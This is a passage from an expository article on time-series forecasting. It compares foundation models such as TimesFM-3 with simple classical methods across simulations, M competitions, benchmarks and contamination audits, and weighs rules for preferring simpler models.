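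Ebrahim and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the parameters they had picked. They drew new parameters at random for every series, and in some versions made extreme shocks more common or shifted about 3% of the past values to create outliers. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the smallest worst ratio among the classical methods was between 2.09 and 2.32. Outliers reduced AutoARIMA's lead on long seasonal series and eliminated it at one of the three lengths.

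The ratio of a method's error to the best method's error can improve simply because the best method gets worse. This happened in another version, where the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being told about it. AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about level with TimesFM-3's 1.55, although its forecasts had not improved. In its worst scenario, its MASE was 2.30 with or without the information. Seasonal naive, the best method there when it knew about the yearly pattern, went from 1.09 to 4.26 without it. TimesFM-3 then had the lowest MASE, at 1.45.

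### How far the results carry over

The tester chooses the scenarios, and that choice can decide the result. If Ebrahim and colleagues had left out the two scenarios with only two yearly cycles, AutoARIMA's worst ratio would have been 1.62 instead of 2.22. Drawing parameters at random reduces the tester's freedom, but someone still has to choose the processes and the parameter ranges. A fairer approach is to let supporters of each method propose scenarios before anyone runs the test.

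Simulated series may also be unlike real ones. The researchers compared theirs with 1,000 monthly series from a forecasting competition, using measures such as the strength of the trend and seasonal pattern. The original simulations included close matches for 48.5% of the real series, compared with 75.8% for the version with random parameters.

For each real series, the researchers used the ten most similar simulated ones to predict how TimesFM-3's error would compare with AutoARIMA's. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results. The simulations are useful for finding weaknesses, such as the failure with two yearly cycles, but a shop can't use them to predict which method will be more accurate for a particular product.

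Simulated series may also favour a foundation model that was trained on similar ones. Generating them with new random numbers ensures that the model has not memorised them, but it may still have learned the type of process behind them. TimesFM-3's training data include synthetic series, possibly from similar processes. At the same level of difficulty, TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was about 4–6% larger on the processes that no classical method includes. Training on similar series could explain that, but AutoARIMA would be expected to do worse on those processes anyway.

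### Average case and worst case

One method can do better than another on average but worse in its worst case. In the main comparison, seasonal naive had a lower average ratio than Theta but a higher worst ratio. At steps 25 to 48, TimesFM-3 was closer to the best method than AutoARIMA was in the median scenario, but its worst ratio was larger.

An average also depends on how often each scenario occurs, and a study that counts 36 scenarios equally won't match any particular business. Suppose all of a chain's products behave like the seasonal ARIMA series. New products have 24 months of history and established ones have 96:

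| Method | MASE, new products | MASE, established products | Average with 10% new | Average with 30% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 2.284 | 0.886 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.321 | 1.124 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.029 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

AutoARIMA has a lower average than TimesFM-3 when fewer than about 20% of the products are new, but TimesFM-3 has the better worst case whatever the share of new products. A chain that can tolerate poor forecasts for a few products should compare the methods by their averages, while one that could run out of a vital product should give more weight to the worst case.

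Seasonal naive beats both here, on average and in the worst case. The chain could do even better by using seasonal naive for new products and AutoARIMA for established ones, which gives an average of 0.90 when 10% of the products are new. This works because the chain knows how much history each product has. Choosing a method would be much harder if it depended on something the chain couldn't observe, such as whether a product's sales were about to level off.

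## What comparisons of simple and complex methods have found

A simulation can show the conditions under which a method fails, but not how often they occur in real series. Since the 1980s, forecasters have therefore also compared methods on large collections of real series. In the early comparisons, simple methods did at least as well as complex ones. Since about 2018, models trained across many series have won more often, and large pre-trained networks now lead the public benchmarks. The size of their lead depends heavily on which simple methods they are compared with.

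### The first three M competitions

The M competitions are named after Spyros Makridakis, who organised them. In the early ones, entrants received the history of each series, and the organisers scored their forecasts against later values the entrants had not seen. Green and Armstrong summarise the first three competitions using the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value.

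The first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 series. The two simplest suitable methods, the naive forecast and basic exponential smoothing, were both applied after removing the seasonal pattern. They were at least as accurate as the 16 more complex methods, and their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 34% lower than the complex methods' average. In the second competition, in 1993, the simple methods had a 27% advantage over seven more complex approaches, although five of the seven were forecasts by experts who had extra information. In the third, M3, which used 3,003 series, the advantage was less than 1%.

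Green and Armstrong suggest that the gap closed because entrants had learned from the earlier results and stopped submitting the methods that failed badly. The figures also have a weakness, because they average over all the complex methods, including the failures, while a forecaster has to choose only one. Theta, the best performer in M3, had a percentage error about 4% lower than that of a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods.

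Neural networks did poorly in this period. In M3, a neural network was 3.4% less accurate than exponential smoothing with a trend that levels off. A later competition, whose results were published in 2011, included 22 neural network methods, and the typical one was 4% less accurate than the naive forecast. Each series had at most a few hundred observations, and most of these networks were trained on one series at a time.

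### Green and Armstrong's review

By 2015, Green and Armstrong had found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% higher on average than simple ones.

| Type of method | Papers | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error of complex methods |
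|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation | 17 | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 8 | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combinations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

Green and Armstrong searched the internet for studies, followed up references and wrote to researchers. They say they looked especially for evidence that complexity helped, and they repeatedly asked other forecasters for it. That should have worked against their conclusion. But they also drew on a journal issue about simplicity that they had edited, and on their own earlier work. They call their estimate crude and don't claim to have found every study.

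Green and Armstrong's definition of "simple" matters more than their search for studies. They call a method simple if its users can understand it, but they judged this themselves instead of asking users. They also set aside most of the studies that other researchers suggested, because those studies defined complexity by the number of variables in a model. So their review doesn't show whether models with more variables forecast worse. They even count Graefe's 27-variable election model as a success for simplicity.

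Some of the other classifications are debatable. In M3, the simple group included Rule-Based Forecasting, an expert system that Armstrong had helped develop and that had dozens of rules. The review also treats averaging several forecasts as simple, even though it may require running several methods. Simple methods would show a smaller advantage if these two were classed as complex.

The 27% figure also combines results from very different problems. One comparison found that people acting out a conflict predicted its outcome with 47% less error than game theory experts, which has little to do with overfitting. The review is good evidence that the complex methods forecasters had tried by 2015 often failed to improve on simple ones. It is much weaker evidence of why they failed, and it doesn't cover later methods.

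### Why averaging forecasts works

Suppose one method forecasts sales of 110 lamps, another forecasts 96, and the shop sells 100. The forecasts miss by 10 and 4, or 7 on average. The average of the two forecasts is 103, which misses by only 3 because the errors partly cancel out. If the forecasts had been 110 and 104, both too high, their average would have missed by 7, the same as their average error. Averaging the forecasts can therefore never give a larger error than the methods' average error, though it can give a larger error than the better method.

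If k unbiased forecasts each have an error variance of v, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If each forecast's error has variance v = 100 and the errors have pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance from 100 to 67. Averaging ten reduces it to 55, and adding more can't bring it below 50. Most of the benefit comes from the first few forecasts, and the benefit is larger when the methods make different mistakes.

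A forecaster who wants to give better methods more weight has to estimate the weights. If two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 100 and 200, the best possible weights, two-thirds and one-third, give a combined variance of 67, and equal weights give 75. With a short record, errors in estimating the weights can easily add more than 8 to the variance. Equal weights become a bad choice when one method is much worse. In this example, if the worse forecast's variance were above 300, the better forecast alone would be more accurate than the equally weighted average.

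Green and Armstrong cite a 1989 review of 209 studies and conclude from it that complex ways of combining forecasts can't be relied on to beat a plain average. In a later study of school revenues, a complex combination raised the error from 5.5% to 10.7%.

### M4, M5 and M6

The M4 competition in 2018 used 100,000 time series. According to its organisers, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. Their main benchmark was also a combination, the average of three exponential smoothing methods.

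The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, had a percentage error 9.4% lower than that benchmark's. His method used exponential smoothing to estimate each series' own level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network trained on many series to learn how the series tended to develop. The runner-up, whose percentage error was 6.6% lower than the benchmark's, averaged the forecasts of nine standard methods, with weights that a machine-learning model chose from the features of each series.

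Both methods were complex, but neither relied on a flexible model to learn everything from one short series. The six entries that used only machine learning did much worse. None beat the combination benchmark, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

Machine learning did better still in M5, in 2020. Entrants forecast four weeks of daily sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, along with totals for departments, stores and states, for a total of 42,840 series. The winning entry averaged several decision-tree models, each trained on many products at once. Its error was 22.4% lower than that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing.

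Sales data suit this approach because products share many influences. Five years of daily data for one product contain only five Thanksgivings and perhaps two or three price changes, far too few to estimate their effects. Data for thousands of products include thousands of price changes. The competition also supplied prices and a calendar of events, which the exponential smoothing benchmark did not use, so part of the winner's lead came from using more information.

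Luck may also explain part of the lead, since 5,507 teams competed on a single four-week test period. Only 7.5% of them beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. M5 therefore supports two conclusions that people often present as conflicting: a good machine-learning model could beat exponential smoothing comfortably, and most attempts to do so failed.

A more recent inventory competition, VN2, had a similar result. Svetunkov reports in *The Menace of ML* (2026) that only 25 of more than 180 participants beat the benchmark, which used the average of the last 13 weeks with a simple seasonal adjustment. The competition tested ordering decisions as well as forecasts, so some participants may have forecast well but ordered badly.

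In the M6 competition, which ran for a year from early 2022, teams forecast the returns of 100 stocks and funds before anyone knew the outcomes. They gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat it, and the best did so by only about 2%, as one might expect when so little of the variation in stock returns is predictable.

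### Linear models against transformers

While the M competitions were moving towards models trained on many series at once, other researchers were trying transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe how one of these models, Informer, set the pattern for later work, in which researchers tested each new model on the same few datasets, forecasting 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead.

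In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed that one-layer linear models beat the leading transformers on these benchmarks, often by a wide margin. Their simplest model forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. When it uses 96 past values to forecast the next 96, it has 9,312 parameters, including intercepts, whereas the transformers had millions. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled the past values in exchange-rate data, the transformers' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the transformers were making little use of the values' order.

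The finding exposed a serious weakness in those particular transformers, but it didn't hold for transformers in general. Within months, other researchers introduced PatchTST, a transformer that reads short runs of consecutive values instead of single time points, and it beat the linear models on the same benchmarks. On GIFT-Eval, a newer and broader benchmark, PatchTST has about 15% less error than seasonal naive, while DLinear, one of the 2022 linear models, has about 6% more.

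Progress on the older datasets has slowed. In *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that new models improved accuracy on ETT, a set of electricity transformer data, by 14.98% in 2022, 7.77% in 2023, 3.93% in 2024 and 3.51% in 2025. They also trained five kinds of model on each of 940 series and took the lowest error for each. That error had a correlation of 0.78 with a measure of how much the patterns in a series vary from one stretch to the next.

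Wang and colleagues use this relationship to identify datasets with little room for improvement. They treat the best result from five existing models, each trained on one series at a time, as the limit, so a different kind of model could do better. Still, researchers probably learn little about forecasting from a model that wins on ETT by 1%.

### Standings in late 2026

Researchers have since turned to time-series foundation models. GIFT-Eval tests them on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. fev-bench uses 100 tasks, some of which include extra variables such as known future prices. A third benchmark, TIME, has 98 combinations.

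In *Timestral*, Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) give the standings as of 15 October 2026. Each score in the next table is the geometric mean, over all tasks, of the model's MASE divided by that of seasonal naive. A score of 0.66 means about 34% less error than seasonal naive.

| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, largest version | 209 million | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.605 |
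| t0-gamma | 256 million | 0.661 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.622 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2.5 billion | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.675 |
| Chronos-2 | about 120 million | 0.698 | 0.662 | 0.645 |
| Timestral, smallest version | 5 million | 0.705 | 0.652 | 0.655 |

Timestral's makers reported these figures themselves, without standard errors. Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 on GIFT-Eval is only 1.4%. The bigger change is that many of the top models now have similar errors. A year after Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, 17 other entries had a lower error than Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, but the best of them was only about 6% lower.

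Parameter counts explain little of the ranking on fev-bench, where the smallest Timestral model beats Toto 2.0 with about 1/500 as many parameters. Timestral's pre-training used only synthetic series, and a shorter second stage added real ones, so the choice of training data may matter more than model size.

Because the test data are public and fixed, developers can keep adjusting their models until the scores improve. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by taking real series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and strengthening one feature of each by a random amount, for example by making a trend steeper. Anyone can repeat the procedure to create a new test. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate of seven foundation models on at least five of the eight features in every set of tests, so its high standing doesn't depend entirely on the original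 test data. Zhang and colleagues did not include Timestral.

### How good are the simple methods in these tests?

None of the comparisons in the last section included a carefully tuned classical method. Zhang and colleagues compared the foundation models with four very simple baselines, such as a straight-line trend. Ebrahim and colleagues mention a wider criticism that evaluations of foundation models use poorly tuned classical methods instead of the combinations of methods that win competitions. In their own simulations, the gap between TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA was much smaller than in the benchmark tables.

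*Don't Learn the Shape* (Honda, 2026) shows how much the choice of simple method matters. Its method, FLAIR, fits each series separately and assumes that a repeating pattern keeps its shape while its overall level changes. Suppose an office used an average of 5% of its daily electricity between 6 and 7 pm over the last two days. If FLAIR forecasts a total of 300 units for tomorrow, it forecasts 15 for that hour. It forecasts the daily total with a small ridge regression. For hourly data, FLAIR estimates only 28 numbers per series.

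The next table gives its score on GIFT-Eval, on the same scale as before.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 |
| FLAIR | 0.838 |
| PatchTST | 0.849 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 |
| Exponential smoothing (the better of two versions) | 1.067 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.074 |

The difference in accuracy between FLAIR and PatchTST is not statistically significant. FLAIR completed the whole benchmark in 22 minutes on one processor core, without training on other series.

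The classical baselines did worse than repeating the last season, which suggests that their standard settings suit these data badly. TimesFM-3, a leading foundation model, has 38% lower error than exponential smoothing but only 20% lower error than FLAIR, a better simple method. Comparing it with FLAIR instead of exponential smoothing therefore removes more than half of its apparent lead over classical methods, though the remaining lead is still substantial.

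Honda also tried eight more complex ways of estimating the shape, including smoothing it and allowing a second pattern. None was significantly better than averaging the last two cycles, and two were significantly worse. This is another case in which estimation error can outweigh the benefit of extra detail.

FLAIR was less accurate than seasonal naive in 19 of the 97 tests. It did best on series that keep the same shape from cycle to cycle, a regularity that Honda measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.9, FLAIR beat Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model, in 13 of 21 tests, but at lower values it won only 12 of 72. Honda recommends FLAIR for series with regularity of at least 0.77 and at least ten complete cycles. The 0.77 threshold looks too low, since FLAIR beat Chronos-Bolt in only one of the eight tests between 0.79 and 0.9.

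### Contamination

The foundation models' lead could also be smaller than it appears if they were trained on the test data. As mentioned earlier, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that only about 6% of 401 datasets were new to all 22 foundation models.

Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because people rename, rescale and shorten datasets as they pass them on. For example, the same dataset is called "Electricity" in one collection and "ECL" in another. A dataset on Australian electricity demand was used to train some models and to test others, including Chronos and TimesFM, on unseen data.

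Meyer and colleagues distinguish this direct leakage from indirect leakage, in which the training data include related series from the test period. For example, a model trained on German share prices from early 2020 may forecast the pandemic crash in US prices even if its training data include nothing from the US. Removing the test series from the training data doesn't prevent indirect leakage.

Ebrahim and colleagues report that even a 0.1% overlap between training and test data can change the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without related series from the test period and found that the error differed by about 12% on average.

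An audit from November 2026 found evidence to the contrary. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared the errors of the original Chronos models on daily rainfall at two groups of US weather stations. The models' training data include records from the first group but not from the second, which consists of neighbouring stations in the same network. Yang and colleagues confirmed this day by day for 299 test periods from 2010 to 2014.

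If having seen the records helped, the models should have forecast the first group of stations better, but they did slightly worse. The researchers calculated that rainfall at those stations was harder to forecast and adjusted for the difference. After the adjustment, the largest advantage consistent with the data was 5.2%, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby stations recording the same storms. As a check, they used models from three other families whose published training data don't include these stations, which gave a limit of 5.8%.

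A second experiment helps to explain the small effect. The researchers added copies of test series to the training data and continued training six models. Most models had to be trained on a copy between 8 and 80 times before they forecast it noticeably better, and one showed no improvement after 320. Chronos's original training included each day of these rainfall records only about once.

The audit covers one family of models and one type of data. Its error measure is the one Chronos was trained to minimise. MASE was unsuitable because about 73% of the days were dry, so the models usually forecast zero whatever they had learned. The audit also provides little evidence about indirect leakage, because the models were trained on weather data related to both groups of stations.

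If a limit of about 6% applied to the main benchmarks, contamination could not explain TimesFM-3's 20% lead over FLAIR. But it could easily determine the order of the top models, because Timestral and Chronos-2 differ by only 6% on GIFT-Eval.

### Live tests

The surest way to avoid contamination is to have models forecast values that don't exist yet. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this with public data such as river flows, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. It scores the forecasts when the actual values arrive.

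A June 2026 study compared eight foundation models with four classical methods on ten datasets. On squared error, seven of the eight foundation models had a better average rank than every classical method, and TimesFM-2.5 came first. This is strong evidence that foundation models have a real advantage over simple methods, although the eighth, Toto 1.0, came last, behind even seasonal naive.

The rankings changed when Wen and colleagues scored the full range of outcomes each model predicted. Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 led, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which do well on the fixed benchmarks, fell towards the bottom, with TimesFM-2.5 below ARIMA. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to changing conditions, but Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 took the top two places on squared error over the same dates. Poorly estimated ranges would fit that pattern better than a general failure to adapt. So would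 a technical problem, because the benchmark scores any model that supplies only a single forecast as if it had given that value a 100% probability.

The order changed again in four later weekly rankings based on the same measure. First place passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, models that had been near the bottom in June.

Some of this movement must be luck. If all 12 methods were equally good, a method's average rank over ten independent datasets would still vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1. TimesFM-2.5's lead over Chronos-2 on squared error was 0.5. A live test prevents contamination, but it needs many datasets and many months to rank nearly equal models.

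### Conditions that favour each side

Simple methods have an advantage when each model has only a short history to learn from. Green and Armstrong describe a study that forecast television audiences for 12 sporting events from 34 earlier ones. A regression with one variable had 37% less error than two regressions with more variables. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, used 3 to 12 months of data from each of 3,220 software projects to forecast how actively people would maintain them. A random forest did at least as well as a neural network that took far longer to train, though neither method is simple to explain.

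Having many related series to learn from favours complex models, as the M5 competition showed. Pre-trained models have loosened this condition somewhat, because a shop with only one product can now use a model trained on other people's data. That helps only if the shop's sales behave like something in the training data.

Noise limits how much any method can improve accuracy. In the M5 competition, the winner's error was less than half that of the exponential smoothing benchmark for total sales, but only about 3% lower for individual products in individual stores. Random variation largely averages out in the total, so a good model can capture more of the pattern. A company that orders stock product by product can expect an improvement closer to 3%.

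A stable pattern can favour either simple or complex methods. With enough history, a small model like FLAIR can capture nearly everything that matters in the pattern, but a larger model can also learn its finer details. Sudden changes make both kinds of model less accurate. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the flow of the Potomac River dropped sharply, and ARIMA and the foundation models they highlight all reacted too slowly.

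There is less evidence on the effect of forecast horizon. In a study of air passenger numbers, exponential smoothing had about 11% less error than the average of ten complex econometric models, and it was more accurate at horizons of one, two and three years. In Wen and colleagues' wave-height example, the forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex began with plausible waves but flattened towards a constant further ahead. The historical average would have forecast roughly that constant from the start.

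## The argument for the simplest method that matches the most accurate

In the lamp shop, exponential smoothing has a MASE of 0.95 and a neural network has 0.93. Many forecasters would tell the owner to use smoothing anyway, on the strength of a rule with three steps:

1. Measure the out-of-sample error of every method on the same dates and find the lowest.
2. Keep each method whose error the data can't distinguish from the lowest, and each one whose error is higher by less than a margin fixed beforehand.
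3. Use the simplest of the methods kept.

Under this rule, the shop would choose a complex method whenever its advantage in accuracy is both clear and large enough to matter. If the shop always used the simplest method, it would forecast by repeating last month's sales even if smoothing cut the error in half.

In step 2, a longer test leaves fewer methods indistinguishable from the best but doesn't change the margin, which depends on the consequences of errors. If indistinguishability were the only condition, a forecaster who favours simple methods could get one accepted by running a weak test. With four forecast origins instead of 40, for example, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.08, and even a method with a MASE of 1 could pass.

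### Simplicity does not ensure accuracy

People often defend the rule with Ockham's razor. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, explains that the name covers a variety of principles that all treat simplicity as a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, most philosophers believe that simpler theories are better, other things being equal, and attempts to justify this belief range from theology to probability theory.

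The argument for preferring simple forecasting methods doesn't depend on the claim, made in one version of it, that simpler theories are more likely to be true. In Kolassa's simulation, the data were seasonal, yet the model without seasonality forecast better than the correct one.

Critics in machine learning rightly reject another version of the argument as a general law, namely that if two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will forecast better. How much noise a model has fitted depends on how many possibilities the forecaster searched, and a forecaster can search a great many before choosing a very simple model. If the owner has 48 months of sales and 1,000 useless predictors, all independent and normally distributed, the best single predictor will typically explain about 22% of the variation in sales. A regression on ten of them chosen in advance would explain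 about 21%. The two models have fitted about the same amount of noise, although the first has two coefficients and the second has 11.

Greater complexity can also improve accuracy, as when an average of ten forecasts beats most of the forecasts in it.

The rule survives this objection because it compares models by their errors on data that played no part in fitting or choosing them. Only then does it use simplicity, to choose among models with nearly equal errors. That preference for simplicity needs a separate justification, and the usual one rests on four premises.

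### Small measured gains are often luck

The network's lead of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error of 0.025, so it could easily be due to chance in which dates were tested, especially if the owner tried 20 networks and kept the best.

But if the owner tried only one network, luck in the test dates may just as easily have reduced its measured advantage as increased it, so 0.02 remains the best estimate from the test alone. An owner for whom the extra complexity has no drawbacks should then use the network, because failing to find a clear difference is no reason to prefer the method that scored worse.

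One reply is that the owner knows more than the test results. Competent methods usually have similar accuracy, so a measured gap is probably larger than the true one. If the true gaps between such methods vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 and everything is normally distributed, then

expected true gap = measured gap × 0.02² ÷ (0.02² + standard error²)

This gives about 0.008 with 40 origins and 0.017 with 400. The network is still more likely than not to be the better method, but after 40 origins the owner should expect less than half the measured gain. Smoothing is therefore the better choice only if the network also has some disadvantage.

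### Small real gains may not last

David Hand, a statistician who worked on bank lending, made the best-known argument for such a disadvantage in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He was writing about classification, such as predicting which borrowers will default, and argued that most of the reported progress since the early linear methods might disappear in practice.

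His argument begins with diminishing returns. Later predictors add less to a model because they mostly duplicate information it already has. In one of his examples, every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor. The first predictor explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8 percentage points, the third 4 and the fourth 2.5.

Hand then took ten data sets at random and compared the best published result he could find for each with the result from linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with a straight boundary. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the largest class. The comparison somewhat favours the complex methods, because the best of many published results partly reflects luck.

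The last part of the argument is that a complex method's advantage may fade as conditions change. Complex methods get their extra accuracy from fine details of the training data, and Hand expects those details to change sooner than the broad pattern. He tested this on personal loans from a UK bank, fitting a linear rule and a decision tree to 2,500 early customers and applying both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known the training customers' outcomes, and could not have used the tree, until about the time its lead was already shrinking.

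The journal printed the paper with several replies. In one of them, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) objected to measuring progress as a share of the possible improvement over guessing. On a set of image data, guessing gave an error rate of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method achieved 91% of the improvement, but it made almost six times as many errors as the best method. Friedman pointed out that if a program for reading zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

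Friedman is right that costs depend on errors, but the ratio of error rates can also mislead. The relevant figure is the number of extra errors, which here is 69 per 1,000 images. In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepts the zip code example but supposes that handwriting on envelopes changes little. Where conditions change quickly, he would put little trust in a reduction in the error rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, even though it is tenfold. He adds that statistical significance doesn't help, because a test on the wrong population can still give a highly significant result.

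Friedman also objects that modern methods don't have to follow the training data closely. A forecaster who expects conditions to change can increase the penalty beyond what cross-validation recommends. An old method also limits how closely it fits, but by a fixed and arbitrary amount. Hand agrees, but answers that if nobody knows how much extra penalty is needed, there is no reason to expect the heavily penalised modern method to do better than the old one. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either method, so the simple one has an advantage only if it requires fewer resources.

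Stine, in another *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing. Hand replied that someone could answer any such example by building a still more elaborate model that allowed for the change. This is fair, but it makes his thesis hard to test. His loan example covers one bank, and it shows the tree's lead fading but doesn't show the linear method overtaking it. The hospital networks described earlier kept their accuracy better than simpler regressions did, so small gains don't always fade.

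The owner can check this on past data. If the network is much more accurate than smoothing in the first months after each refit but only slightly more accurate a year later, the owner should compare the two methods' accuracy over the whole period between refits.

### Complexity costs money and understanding

People have to build a complex model, maintain its data supply, check it for failures and explain its forecasts. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) argue in *Wielding Occam's razor* that retailers can reduce computation without losing accuracy. Their framework weighs forecasting performance against the computation required, and leaves a smaller set of models to consider than the large families that forecasting software now searches.

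Practical constraints can matter a great deal in choosing a method, as they do in lending. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, writing as a consultant in credit scoring, reports that lenders still mostly used simple regressions, although better predictions would have been worth a great deal and competitors would quickly have copied any improvement. Lenders have to justify each predictor operationally and legally, which is harder for one that helps only in combination with others. The oldest data are often three years old when a model goes into use, and the lender may then keep the model for three years or more. This is good evidence that simple models had a practical advantage in lending, though it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from accuracy under changed conditions and how much from the need to explain decisions.

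Understanding the method also helps when the owner knows something the data don't contain yet. When the furniture store next door closes, an owner who uses smoothing can work out how far the forecast has already fallen and subtract the rest of the expected drop. An owner who uses a network could also subtract 20 lamps, but would find it harder to tell whether the forecast already reflected the closure.

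The more complex model isn't always the more expensive one, which is a problem for this premise. Comparing the models' costs directly avoids this problem. If the larger model is cheaper to buy, run and repair, and easier to explain, this premise is a reason to choose it.

The rule also saves less work than it seems to, because the owner can't measure the network's error without first building the network. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, recommends a "simplicity-first methodology" that avoids this work. The forecaster starts with the simplest method and tries a more complex one only if the simple one is unacceptable.

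Holte's results show the risk of stopping early. He compared always guessing the largest class with decision trees of one and two levels on 15 data sets. On four of them, the second level added more accuracy than the first. On one, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 80.0% with one level, then rose to 88.6% with two. Someone who stopped when the first level failed to help would have missed the gain. It is safer to decide in advance what accuracy would be acceptable and keep trying more complex methods until one reaches it.

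### Small gains often change no decision

The shop orders lamps in boxes of 12. Forecasts of 101 and 104 both lead to an order of nine boxes, so in that month the choice of method makes no difference.

Small improvements in a forecast still have value on average when orders are rounded to whole boxes. If two forecasts differ by one lamp, the orders will differ in only about one month in 12, but then they will differ by a whole box. Averaged over many months, the difference in orders is still one lamp.

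With a single product, the owner may replace the model before a small gain in accuracy makes any difference. A chain with thousands of products will meet cases where it does every day, so it receives the average benefit fairly reliably. Small gains can also matter when each error is serious. Hand himself gives medical screening and data compression as examples. A screening test that correctly classifies an additional 0.1% of people gets 1,000 more right per million screened, provided the improvement carries over to the people who come for screening.

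This premise therefore depends on scale, and it supports simple methods in a small shop but only weakly in a supermarket chain. Some decisions don't depend on the forecast at all. If a shop has a contract to take 100 lamps a month, even a large improvement in the forecast is worth nothing until the contract ends.

### The one-standard-error rule

The most widely used rule for preferring simpler models comes from a 1984 book on decision trees by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman and others. One tree size may have the lowest error in cross-validation only by chance, so they chose the smallest tree whose error was within one standard error of the lowest. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), they reported that this made their trees less unstable.

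With K groups of test data, the usual calculation is

standard error = standard deviation of the K groups' errors ÷ √K

Say the best tree has 12 end points and an average error of 100, and the errors of ten groups have a standard deviation of 19. The standard error is 6, so the cut-off is 106. A tree with five end points and an error of 104 would be chosen instead.

For the lamp shop, the natural standard error to use is that of the gap between the two methods on the same dates. With 40 origins it is 0.025, which is larger than the gap of 0.02, so the rule selects smoothing. With 400 origins it is 0.008, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors and smoothing no longer qualifies.

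The original rule gives a different result because it uses the standard error of the best method's own score, which doesn't account for hard months being hard for both methods. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.095 with 40 origins and 0.03 with 400. The cut-offs are 1.025 and 0.96, so smoothing qualifies both times, even though the direct comparison over 400 origins clearly favours the network.

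*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found the same fault when estimating the number of resonances, or peaks, in nuclear reaction data. The original rule gave far too few. A modified rule that allows for the correlation between the models' scores came close to the true number.

Even the standard error can be badly wrong. With more than two groups, any two training sets in cross-validation overlap, so the groups' errors aren't independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) cites a proof that a single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of the standard error. In simulations of penalised regressions, *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) compared the usual estimate with the true value, and the ratio ranged from about 0.23 to 2.3.

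The same study found that the rule was often better at identifying which variables matter but worse at prediction. On Boston house prices, the model with the lowest cross-validation error predicted new data better than the one-standard-error choice in 52–57% of random splits. On a set of gene data with more variables than observations, it did so in 56–59%. The rule therefore usually gives up a little accuracy for simplicity. *Cross validation for model selection* (2022) accepts that loss when the aim is to understand a system, as it often is for ecologists.

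The loss can be much larger when the signal is weak. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) tested the rule on regressions that several sites fit together without pooling their data. In the standard setting, the rule selected variables more accurately but raised the mean squared error on test data from 29.07 to 30.91. With a weak signal, it removed every variable in 98% of runs. A noisy test has a large standard error, so the rule accepts even the simplest model, as in the lamp shop's test with four origins.

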